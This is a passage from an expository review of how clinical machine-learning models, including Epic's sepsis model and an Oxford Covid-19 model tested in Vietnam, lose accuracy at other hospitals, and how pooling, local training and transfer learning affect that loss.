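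Results for the same model in two places are more informative. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists several such results, and the loss of accuracy differs between types of data.

| Type of data | Measure | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Electrical activity of the brain | Accuracy | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| Body fluids | AUROC | 0.83 | 0.72 |
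| Voice, first model | AUROC | 0.89 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Voice, second model | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Movement or handwriting | Balanced accuracy | about 82% | about 38–65% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. The last model lost that much balanced accuracy when researchers tested it on people who spoke a language it had not been trained on. Speech and writing differ between languages for reasons unrelated to Parkinson's disease, which may explain why these models did so badly. There are too few models of each type to be sure, and accuracy also depends on how many of the test patients have the disease.

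Newer studies also give little sign that the problem is going away. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reviewed models that use scans to predict whether treatment before surgery will eliminate a tumour of the gullet. From 2019 to 2026, AUROCs rose slightly in internal tests and fell in external ones. External tests may have become more demanding, so the fall does not prove that newer models transfer less well.

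### Publication bias and changes in case mix

Researchers and journals may be less willing to publish a model that fails at a second hospital. If so, the real losses in accuracy are larger than the published ones. Yu and colleagues list publication bias as a possible limitation of their review. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign of it in their data, but they note that researchers who test a model elsewhere may have designed it to work elsewhere. Models that haven't been tested elsewhere could therefore lose more accuracy than the 84 that have.

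Bias in internal results, by contrast, can make the drop in accuracy at other hospitals look larger. Researchers often try several algorithms and report the one with the highest internal AUROC, and Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded that best result for each study. The highest AUROC is usually a little inflated by chance, so it would tend to fall even in new patients at the same hospital. Small studies add to this bias. The colitis reviewers found signs of publication bias in the internal results, and when they removed one small study that had probably overfitted, the average internal AUROC dropped from 0.83 to 0.78.

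Researchers can separate this kind of optimism from the effect of changing hospitals by testing a model on new patients both at its own hospital and at another one. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, 2022) describes such a test at three German hospitals. A company's software trained separate models at each hospital to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury, using the same design. The average AUROC at discharge was 0.948 on past records and 0.942 when the models ran live at their own hospitals in 2021. When the researchers gave each hospital's live data to the models from the other two, the average was 0.863, so almost all of the loss came from changing hospitals.

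The company that makes the software ran the study. A prediction at discharge is too late to help the patient, and at the end of the first day in hospital, when a warning would be more useful, the average live AUROC was only 0.831 even for the local models. In one example, a patient developed delirium after surgery at a heart and diabetes centre. All three hospitals' models had predicted a risk of delirium before the operation, but only the centre's own model showed how much the risk rose afterwards.

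Changes in case mix can also make the loss of accuracy look larger or smaller than it is, because AUROC is lower where patients are more alike. A much higher AUROC at a new hospital is more likely to come from differences in the patients than from an unusually good model. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes one whose AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in patients from the Mayo Clinic. The reviewers suggest that the two groups may have had different rates of progression to cancer. A different rate would not change the AUROC by itself, so the patients probably differed in other ways too.

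Some external datasets are also too easy. Yu and colleagues found the largest gain on a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. They warn that text or markers in the images can also raise performance on external data, the kind of shortcut Zech and colleagues found in pneumonia X-rays.

Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest checking for the effect of case mix by training a second model entirely on the new hospital's data and reporting its AUROC alongside the original's. If the original has an AUROC of 0.75 at the new hospital and the local model reaches only 0.77, the patients there are hard to rank and the original has lost little. If the local model reaches 0.90, the original is missing something that the data contain. Overfitting may inflate the local model's AUROC, so the comparison gives an upper limit on the AUROC achievable there.

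### A blood-pressure model that failed in new hospitals

A model can lose all its predictive power at other hospitals, as one did in *When Validation Fails*. It estimated patients' average blood pressure during an intensive care stay from 22 inputs, such as heart rate and laboratory results. It was trained on 7,167 patients from the MIMIC-III database and tested on 1,060 from the eICU database. For systolic pressure, R² fell from 0.248 to −0.024, slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone, and the typical error rose from 14.8 to 18.7 mmHg.

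Six of the 22 inputs were unavailable in eICU, so the researchers filled them in with typical values from MIMIC-III. They built the 16-input version described earlier to check whether this had caused the failure. Its R² was even lower, and they concluded that the difference between institutions had caused the failure. However, its typical error was smaller, at 17.3 mmHg. On the same patients, a smaller error always gives a higher R², so the researchers must have tested the two versions on different groups of patients. Both versions failed, but we can't tell from these results which was worse.

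The researchers then tried three ways to correct the predictions. Linear recalibration adjusts every prediction along a straight line, and isotonic recalibration uses a flexible curve that keeps patients in the same order. The third method retrains the model, giving more weight to the MIMIC-III patients who most resemble those in eICU.

| Correction | R² at the new hospitals |
|---|---|
| None | −0.170 |
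| Linear recalibration | 0.024 |
| Isotonic recalibration | 0.016 |
| Reweighting similar patients | −0.141 |

Even the best of these explains only 2.4% of the variation in blood pressure, which is too little to help a doctor. The recalibration results are also hard to interpret. According to the paper's methods, the researchers fitted the adjustment to MIMIC-III patients, so it used no data from the new hospitals and did not test local recalibration. Yet R² rose by almost 0.2, which is surprisingly large for an adjustment based on the original hospital's data. If the researchers instead fitted it to eICU patients, an R² of 0.024 implies a correlation of only about 0.15 between predicted and actual blood pressure, which is too weak for any recalibration to make the predictions useful.

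The model's failure is an extreme case. It was already weak in Boston, and intensive-care staff measure blood pressure routinely anyway. The paper cites Rockenschaub and colleagues for an average loss of 20–40%, but their review reports a relative decrease of 7–23%.

### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It was already in wide use when independent researchers found that it performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the model uses antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order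 may come too late to be useful.

The second version followed in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues collected data from four health systems as soon as each began using the new version. For comparison, they set each system's threshold so that the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

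| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic | One academic | Six academic and community | One safety-net |
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
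| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version ran in the background on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, and the new version did better in every system. The comparison is slightly biased towards the new version because staff saw only its alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis required both. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version replaced the old one and the hospitals already used sepsis alerts.

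The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only the scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. The typical useful alert came 1.4 hours before that first order at Emory and 7.1 hours before it at Michigan. But false alerts remained common, and staff would need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the system, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

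All four systems had tuned the model, so tuning could explain some of the improvement over the first version. The best evidence on the untuned version comes from 31,951 hospital stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where its AUROC per stay was 0.86. That is within the range of the tuned versions, which suggests the new version can work reasonably well without local data. This comparison can't rule out a benefit from tuning, because the Tufts researchers used a somewhat different definition of sepsis and did not test a tuned version on the same patients.

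At Tufts, a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation, gave a sensitivity of 62%. In Wong and colleagues' study, the same threshold would have given a sensitivity below 60% at Michigan and above 60% in the other three systems. Those three would also have had more false alerts than the table shows.

The site with the highest AUROC did not have the highest PPV. MetroHealth had a higher specificity than Oregon but a lower PPV, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With the same sensitivity and specificity but Oregon's sepsis rate, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 50%.

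The figures also leave out some of the sickest patients. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If these cases count as missed, the threshold that detects 60% of the remaining cases detects only about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without an alert, because they were already so ill on arrival.

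### Why the safety-net hospital had the highest AUROC

The mix of patients probably explains why MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, even though safety-net hospitals often have less money than large academic centres. The study included everyone who visited the emergency department, and half of all encounters at MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less. Most people who go home that quickly are at low risk of sepsis and easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. The typical encounter was just as short at Emory, which had the second-highest AUROC, but lasted about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 at Oregon.

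Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the sepsis model's second version on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it depended heavily on the type of visit.

| Type of visit | Share of encounters | Developed sepsis | AUROC |
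|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit without admission | 68% | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Emergency visit followed by admission | 22% | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Direct admission | 5% | 10.2% | 0.80 |

The model was much less accurate for patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases, than its overall AUROC of 0.89 suggests. Many of the pairs used to calculate that AUROC compare an admitted patient who had sepsis with someone who went home, and the model usually gives the patient with sepsis the higher score. The AUROC can therefore be higher at a hospital with more short emergency visits even if the model is no better there. Wong and colleagues did not report AUROCs by type of visit, so their study doesn't show whether the model was any better at MetroHealth for admitted patients.

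Long stays also give the model more chances to raise a false alert. The typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, and the main analysis counted a stay as flagged if any score passed the threshold. This cannot fully explain the difference in accuracy, because the gap was about as large when the researchers judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours. The AUROC was then 0.75 at Michigan and 0.86 at MetroHealth.

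Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is also better at detecting sepsis from infections that patients already had when they arrived. At MetroHealth, 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Patients who develop sepsis after days in hospital often have other serious illnesses that produce similar signs. In the Massachusetts hospitals, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 for scores from the emergency department, 0.82 from the wards and 0.76 from intensive care.

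The definition of sepsis affected accuracy almost as much as the choice of health system. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions on the same patients and scores. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition US public health officials use to track sepsis, 0.89 with the one Wong and colleagues used, and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's rules for judging hospital care. The type of hospital mattered much less. With the definition Wong and colleagues used, the AUROC was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two smallest. This suggests that differences between the four health systems are due more to their mix of visits than to whether they are academic centres.

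## Why data from a few hospitals may not be enough

Testing a model on more patients from the same hospitals gives a more precise AUROC for those hospitals, but little information about how it would perform in others. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 in four US health systems. Each system had more than 1,000 cases of sepsis, so chance would rarely shift the AUROC there by more than about 0.015. Ten times as many patients would cut that error to about 0.005, but the gap of 0.10 between the highest and lowest AUROCs would remain, and measuring how much hospitals vary would still require results from more hospitals.

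### The likely range at a fifth hospital

If k hospitals have tested a model, the 95% prediction interval for the next one is

mean ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/k)

The mean and SD (standard deviation) are those of the k results. The 1 under the square root accounts for the new hospital's distance from the average, and the 1/k accounts for the error in estimating that average from only k hospitals. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is large when k is small, because a standard deviation based on a few hospitals may be far too low. The formula leaves out the number of patients, on the assumption that each hospital tested enough of them to make sampling error small.

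AUROCs first need to be converted to log-odds, using log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), because the formula assumes a bell-shaped spread and an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Snell, Ensor and colleagues checked this in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (2017). They simulated groups of 1,000 studies, with 500,000 patients in each study, so that almost all the variation came from real differences between studies. The AUROCs were often skewed, but their log-odds were much closer to a bell shape.

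On the log-odds scale, the four sepsis results are 1.516, 1.735, 2.197 and 2.442. Their mean is 1.973 and their standard deviation 0.423. With k = 4, t is 3.18, which gives

1.973 ± 3.18 × 0.423 × √1.25 = 1.973 ± 1.504

Converted back to the AUROC scale, the range for a fifth hospital is about 0.62 to 0.97, so the model could be excellent there or of little help to staff. The 95% confidence interval for the average hospital is much narrower, at 0.79 to 0.93, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model may be far from average.

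If further hospitals had the same mean and spread, the range would narrow as follows.

| Hospitals tested | t | 95% range for the next hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.62–0.97 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.73–0.95 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.74–0.95 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 0.76–0.94 |

Adding hospitals narrows the range, mostly with the first few, but it never shrinks to a single value because the hospitals differ. With only four hospitals, the width of the range is itself uncertain. Snell and colleagues give a more cautious version of the formula, with k − 2 degrees of freedom (where k is the number of hospitals), which widens the range to 0.48 to 0.98.

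Both versions assume that the fifth hospital and the first four were drawn at random from the same group. The first four were all American health systems that used Epic's records software and had tuned the model to their own past patients. A rural hospital with no data team, or a public hospital in another country, may not belong to that group, and its AUROC could easily fall outside the range.

In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) tested eight models on 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries, grouped into 27 sites. One of the best was the 4C Mortality Score, built on patients from 260 UK hospitals. Its average AUROC was 0.80, with a prediction interval of 0.72 to 0.86 for a new site, so it should rank patients reasonably well in most places. Its predicted risks were much less dependable. The prediction interval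 for deaths at a new site ran from 21% to 239% of the number predicted. For a Chinese model by Xie and colleagues, deaths averaged 96% of the number predicted, but the interval ran from 21% to 428%. The 260 hospitals behind the 4C score were all in one country, so their data could not show how death rates differ between countries.

Researchers with data from several hospitals can estimate such a range before anyone else tests their model, through cross-validation that leaves out one hospital at a time. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications*, about emergency abdominal surgery, did this with only seven of its 11 centres, because the other four had fewer than 50 patients each and their results would have been unstable.

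### Local and outside data at 18 Brazilian hospitals

A hospital that doubts an outside model can train its own, but it will have fewer patients to train on. Wichmann, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions*, compared the options using data from 8,477 adults with Covid-19 at 18 Brazilian hospitals between March and August 2020. The hospitals covered all five regions of the country and did not share management or a record system. Of the patients, 28% died in hospital. The models predicted these deaths from 22 routine items, such as age, blood pressure and blood counts, recorded within a day of the Covid-19 test.

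For each hospital, the researchers set aside 30% of its patients for testing and trained models in eight ways.

| Strategy | Hospital's own patients | Patients from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | None |
| 2 | No | All other hospitals |
| 3 | No | Other hospitals in the same region |
| 4 | No | Hospitals in other regions |
| 5 | Yes | All other hospitals |
| 6 | Yes | An equal number, from all hospitals |
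| 7 | Yes | An equal number, from the same region |
| 8 | Yes | An equal number, from other regions |

Training only on a hospital's own patients gave the highest AUROC at 11 of the 18 hospitals, including every one in the Southeast, which supplied the most data. If all eight strategies were equally good, each would have the highest AUROC at about two hospitals by chance, so local data probably had a real advantage. The advantage may have been small, since Wichmann and colleagues say that data from other regions reduced performance only slightly. With few exceptions, every strategy had an AUROC of at least 0.7. The researchers conclude that a hospital could use a model from elsewhere while it collects its own data.

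The test sets were too small to show which strategy was best at any one hospital. The hospitals averaged about 470 patients each, so a typical test set had about 140 patients, of whom about 40 died. An AUROC of 0.80 measured on so few patients has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.89. Testing all the strategies on the same patients removes some of this noise, but a different strategy could still have scored best on a different set of patients.

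The researchers also trained three algorithms for each strategy and reported the one with the highest test AUROC. Selecting the best result this way inflates the results of every strategy, perhaps those of local training most, because models trained on a few hundred patients vary more by chance. With local data, each algorithm performed best at five to seven hospitals, about what we would expect by chance. The local models also had an advantage because their training and test patients came from the same six months of the epidemic. A model trained on more varied patients might have held up better as treatment changed.

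### Pooling several intensive-care databases

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of pooling, using 334,812 intensive-care stays from four databases: one from Amsterdam, one from Switzerland, MIMIC-IV from Boston, and eICU from 208 US hospitals. They trained deep-learning models on each database alone, on three at a time and on all four. For each outcome, the table gives results for the databases where locally trained models had the highest and lowest AUROC.

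| Outcome | Tested on | Trained on the same database | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Death | Switzerland | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Kidney injury | Switzerland | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Sepsis | Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |

The pooled models usually lost 0.03 to 0.05, but they lost 0.14 for kidney injury in Switzerland. They often did about as well as the best model trained on a single outside database. This is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which outside database suits it best, and a bad choice can make a model perform much worse. For example, the kidney-injury model trained only in Amsterdam lost 0.21 in eICU. Models trained on all four databases, including the one used for testing, were generally at least as good as models trained on one.

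Pooling did not fix calibration, as the models often overestimated risk in the database left out of training. Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training methods designed to favour patterns that hold in several hospitals, and none consistently beat ordinary pooling. All their data came from the United States and Western Europe.

Pooling may work better when the data come from many hospitals. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) found in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* that a single model trained across hospitals in the eICU database transferred well to others in it, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with so many US hospitals in the database, the training data nearly always include one similar to the hospital being tested.

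### How many local patients are enough

Data from other hospitals are most useful to a hospital with few patients of its own. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict death in intensive care on 250 to 16,000 stays at a university hospital in Dresden, with and without 55,832 stays from Boston. Adding the Boston data improved predictions when there were few Dresden stays. Beyond a certain number of Dresden stays, models trained only on Dresden data were consistently better.

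| Type of model | Local stays needed to do better without the Boston data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | about 500 |
| Explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input | about 1,250 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | about 4,250 |

Simpler models need fewer patients because they have less to estimate. They also lost less accuracy when moved between the two hospitals without local training. For predicting death, AUROC fell by 0.06 in each direction with logistic regression and by 0.10 to 0.12 with a neural network. A small hospital may therefore do better with a simple local model than with a complex one from elsewhere. The thresholds in the table apply to one pair of hospitals and to simple pooling of their data, in which 55,832 Boston stays far outnumber a few thousand local ones. Giving local patients more weight might keep the outside data useful as the number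 of local patients grows.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, describe the same progression across nine intensive-care databases. A hospital with almost no local data should use the outside model unchanged, one with some data should refit that model, and one with plenty gains nothing from outside data. They cite earlier work by Burger and colleagues in which quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data. If that rule held over a wider range, a hospital would need 100 times as much outside data to match a tenfold increase in its own.

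### When other hospitals' data do harm

Adding another hospital's data helps if the link between a patient's condition and the outcome is the same at both hospitals. In both Dresden and Boston, the risk of death was lowest at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats per minute, and the blood carbon dioxide level with the lowest risk was also similar. But lower oxygen content in the air patients breathed went with a higher risk of death in Boston and a lower one in Dresden. Bohlen and colleagues think that Dresden recorded patients breathing ordinary air as receiving 21% oxygen, so a low value there probably meant a patient who didn't need extra oxygen. Combining the two sets of records would make oxygen content less useful for predicting death at both hospitals.

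Treatment habits cause similar conflicts. Londschien and colleagues point out that vasopressors raise blood pressure everywhere, but the link between receiving them and dying depends on which patients doctors choose to treat. Their training method, anchor regression, is designed to find weights that work across databases. It adds a penalty to the usual sum of squared errors, equal to (γ − 1) × n × (average error)² for each database, where n is its number of observations. The penalty is zero at γ = 1, and a larger γ makes the model less likely to predict too high in one database and too low in another. The method improved predictions most in the databases least like the training data, which is a better result than the five methods achieved in the four-database study.

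Some outcomes depend so much on local practice that pooling data from many hospitals has little chance of working. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will soon need intensive care. Versions trained on many institutions did much worse at one hospital than versions trained there with the same method. The outcome depended on local resources as well as on illness, as hospital admission did in the Malawian pneumonia study. But staff at different hospitals probably describe self-harm in similar words. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) trained the final stage of its model on one hospital's notes and found AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.990 at that hospital and two others. On a measure that combines PPV and sensitivity, the model scored 0.816 at one of the other hospitals, where a locally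 trained version scored 0.824.

Which hospitals are added to the training data can matter as much as how many. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths at 12 US hospitals in eICU, with 1,500 training patients from each. For one hospital, local data alone gave an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, although both additions quadrupled the training data. Adding a random mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

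Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart, and judged the hospitals more similar when this was harder to do. This measure correlated only weakly (−0.30) with the change in AUROC when a model moved between hospitals, but simple comparisons of age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with that change. In the study of bowel cancer surgery, average outcomes did predict how well models transferred, but that study measured calibration, which depends directly on how common the outcome is.

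A model trained on X-rays pooled from several hospitals may also learn to predict disease by recognizing which hospital an image came from. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this problem outweighs the benefit of more images. They used four X-ray collections and nine labels, and compared training on one collection with training on two. For each pair of collections, they calculated accuracy separately for people with and without the disease in each collection, then recorded the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second collection lowered this figure in 43% of cases, even though the test included images from that collection.

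In 37 of the 47 cases that got worse, accuracy rose for patients whom the shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the rest, which is strong evidence that the models used the shortcut. Some of the loss may have occurred simply because adding a hospital with a low disease rate lowers predicted risks, so more patients with the disease fall below a fixed threshold even if the ranking of patients is unchanged. Discarding images until both collections had the same disease rate often but not always helped.

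Krois, Garcia Cantu and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis*, trained networks to mark infections at the roots of teeth on X-rays from Berlin and Lucknow, in northern India. They measured performance pixel by pixel with the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity. A network trained on 500 Berlin images scored 54.1% in Berlin and 32.7% in Lucknow. Matching the brightness and contrast of the Berlin images to Lucknow's did not help, but replacing Berlin training images with Lucknow ones did, and the first 20% made the most difference.

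The score in Lucknow was highest, at 46.1%, when all 500 training images came from there. The total was always 500, so the experiment shows that local images helped more than outside ones, but not whether adding Berlin images to a full Lucknow set would help. The network trained only on Lucknow images still scored 50.9% in Berlin, so it did much better in the other city than the network trained only on Berlin images. Dental treatment may explain part of the difference. About 78% of the Berlin training images showed a root-canal filling, compared with 28% of Lucknow's. The Berlin-trained network scored 42.7% on Lucknow images with fillings or other restorations, but only 25.8% on those without.

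### Foundation models trained on health records

Researchers have recently tried to make better use of large collections of records by training a model on them before choosing an outcome to predict. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) turned each intensive-care stay into a sequence of coded events, such as a blood test order or a move between departments, and trained a network to predict the next event. They then used the network's internal summary of a patient's first 24 hours as the input to a logistic regression for each of 12 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. They compared this method with LightGBM, a form of gradient-boosted trees, on 122,251 stays in Chicago and Boston.

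| Training data | Average AUROC, LightGBM | Average AUROC, event model |
|---|---|---|
| Same health system | 0.793 | 0.810 |
| One other health system | 0.715 | 0.785 |
| All three systems pooled | 0.795 | 0.816 |

The event model's AUROC fell by 0.025 in another health system, while LightGBM's fell by 0.079. The comparison probably favors the event model, because its final logistic regression appears to have used patients from the test system, while the transferred LightGBM models used no local data. Experts had also converted all three systems' records to a common format. Even so, pooling all three systems added only 0.006 to the event model's AUROC and 0.002 to LightGBM's. Outside data helped more when the researchers reduced the local training set, and local training generally caught up after about 3,000 stays.

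Without a common format, a model may be unable to use much of the data in another hospital's records. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) took a model trained at a children's hospital in Toronto and tested it on the Boston data, where 69.8% of the codes were missing from its vocabulary. Its best average AUROC over 13 outcomes was 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a model trained in Boston. The loss was surprisingly small given how little of the record the Toronto model could use.

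Models perform best when they are trained on outside data and then trained further on local data. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) tested a model from elsewhere on emergency patients at Stanford. The unchanged model had an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.823 for gradient-boosted trees trained at Stanford. After further training on Stanford patients (transfer learning), its AUROC rose to 0.861.

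*PULSE-ICU* (2025) reports that a model trained first on outside data and then on 30% of the local data beat models trained from scratch on all the local data. The one exception was eICU, a very large database, where outside training should matter least. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that adding Taiwanese insurance records to US training data improved predictions for US patients, mainly when US data were limited.

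Hospitals that cannot share records can still train a model together through federated training. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends only the model's weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. Burkhart and colleagues found that five to ten rounds gave nearly all of the benefit. In a shorter training run than the one in the table, the average AUROC was 0.781 with federated training, 0.800 with pooled records and 0.787 with each system's own data, so federated training came close to pooling but did not beat local training. Federated training solves the privacy and legal problems of sharing records, but differences between hospitals' patients, treatments and record-keeping still affect the averaged weights.

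## Models moved from high-income to low- and middle-income countries

Hospitals in low- and middle-income countries often have too few digital records to train their own models, so many use models built in high-income countries. In the most direct test of this practice, researchers applied a Covid-19 model from Oxford to patients in Vietnam, where it ranked them little better than guessing. National income alone may not explain this result, because the Vietnamese hospitals differed from the British ones in many other ways, and models have also lost accuracy when researchers moved them from one middle-income country to another.

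### An Oxford Covid-19 model in Vietnam

Early in the pandemic, researchers at Oxford built a model that used routine blood tests and vital signs to identify patients with Covid-19 as they arrived at hospital. In a trial at an Oxford hospital, it typically gave results 16 minutes sooner than a rapid antigen test and almost seven hours sooner than a PCR test. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the approach would work at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi.

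The training data came only from Oxford and included 701 patients with Covid-19 from the first wave and control patients from before the pandemic. The full model uses 25 inputs, but the Vietnamese registry recorded only 14 of them. It lacked counts of eosinophils and basophils, two types of white blood cell that had strongly influenced the full model's predictions. The researchers therefore trained a shorter version on the 14 shared inputs. Its AUROC in British hospitals was 0.76–0.82, compared with 0.86–0.89 for the full model.

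| Test hospital | Patients | Had Covid-19 | AUROC with 14 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 | 8.8% | 0.78–0.80 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 5.3% | 0.81–0.82 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 4.3% | 0.76–0.78 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 12.2% | 0.77–0.80 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,820 | 74.7% | 0.577 |
| Hanoi | 1,611 | 65.4% | 0.515 |

The British ranges cover three algorithms. The Vietnamese figures are for a neural network, which did best there.

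The researchers had set the alert threshold to detect 85% of Covid-19 cases. In Ho Chi Minh City, the model flagged 91% of patients with Covid-19, but also 86% of those without it. About 76% of flagged patients had the disease, compared with 75% of all patients, so a doctor would have learned almost nothing from an alert. In Hanoi, flagged patients were no more likely than unflagged patients to have Covid-19. The threshold also performed inconsistently in Britain, where the share of cases it detected ranged from 69% to 84%.

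### Why the AUROC fell so far

Covid-19 was far more common in the Vietnamese hospitals, but a difference in prevalence alone does not change the AUROC. The missing inputs don't directly explain the gap between the countries, because the British figures in the table come from the same 14-input version of the model. Uncertain diagnoses don't explain the gap either. Staff in Hanoi sometimes relied on a rapid test or a doctor's notes to diagnose Covid-19, but the AUROC was still only 0.492 among patients with a PCR result.

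A more likely cause is that the patients without Covid-19 differed between the two countries. The British data covered people arriving at emergency departments with all sorts of problems. The Vietnamese data came from intensive-care units in infectious-disease hospitals that were receiving severe Covid-19 cases. Yang and colleagues point out that Covid-19 is harder to tell from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg.

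A model's AUROC can fall sharply at a new hospital if the patients without the disease have higher scores there. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation in patients with and without Covid-19. If patients with Covid-19 score 1.2 standard deviations higher on average, the AUROC is Φ(1.2 / √2), or 0.80. If the patients without Covid-19 at a new hospital have other serious infections that raise their scores by 0.9 standard deviations, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and the AUROC falls to Φ(0.3 / √2), or 0.58, even if patients with Covid-19 score the same as before.

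The false alerts in Ho Chi Minh City fit this explanation. The researchers chose a threshold that about 85% of Oxford patients with Covid-19 would exceed, but 86% of the Vietnamese patients without Covid-19 exceeded it too. In Hanoi, a version that used gradient-boosted trees and left missing values blank had an AUROC of 0.427 (95% confidence interval 0.401 to 0.452). Patients there without Covid-19 tended to score higher than patients with it, which suggests that the measurements that distinguished Covid-19 in Oxford were more typical of other illnesses in Hanoi.

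Timing and data errors may also have contributed. The Vietnamese records ran to December 2022, after vaccines and new variants had changed the disease, while the British tests ended in March 2021. Some of the Vietnamese values were probably wrong. The lowest haemoglobin was 11 g/L, which is barely compatible with life, but 11 g/dL would be unremarkable in a sick patient. The researchers suspected a mistake in units or data entry, but kept such values because they wanted to test the model on real records.

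National income may have contributed to some of these differences, for example by limiting which blood tests the hospitals ran. But the study compared emergency patients in a rich country with intensive-care patients in a poorer one, so it can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the ward. A fairer test would use the same model in the same type of unit in both countries, such as general emergency departments or infectious-disease units.

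### Further training on Vietnamese patients

Yang and colleagues then tried transfer learning, continuing to train the Oxford network on patients from one of the Vietnamese hospitals. They used half of that hospital's earliest 40% of patients for training (about 360 people in Ho Chi Minh City and 320 in Hanoi) and the other half to set the threshold. They tested the retrained network on the hospital's later patients and on patients at the other hospital. For comparison, they trained new networks on the same local patients, without the Oxford data.

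| Training | AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford only | 0.577 | 0.515 |
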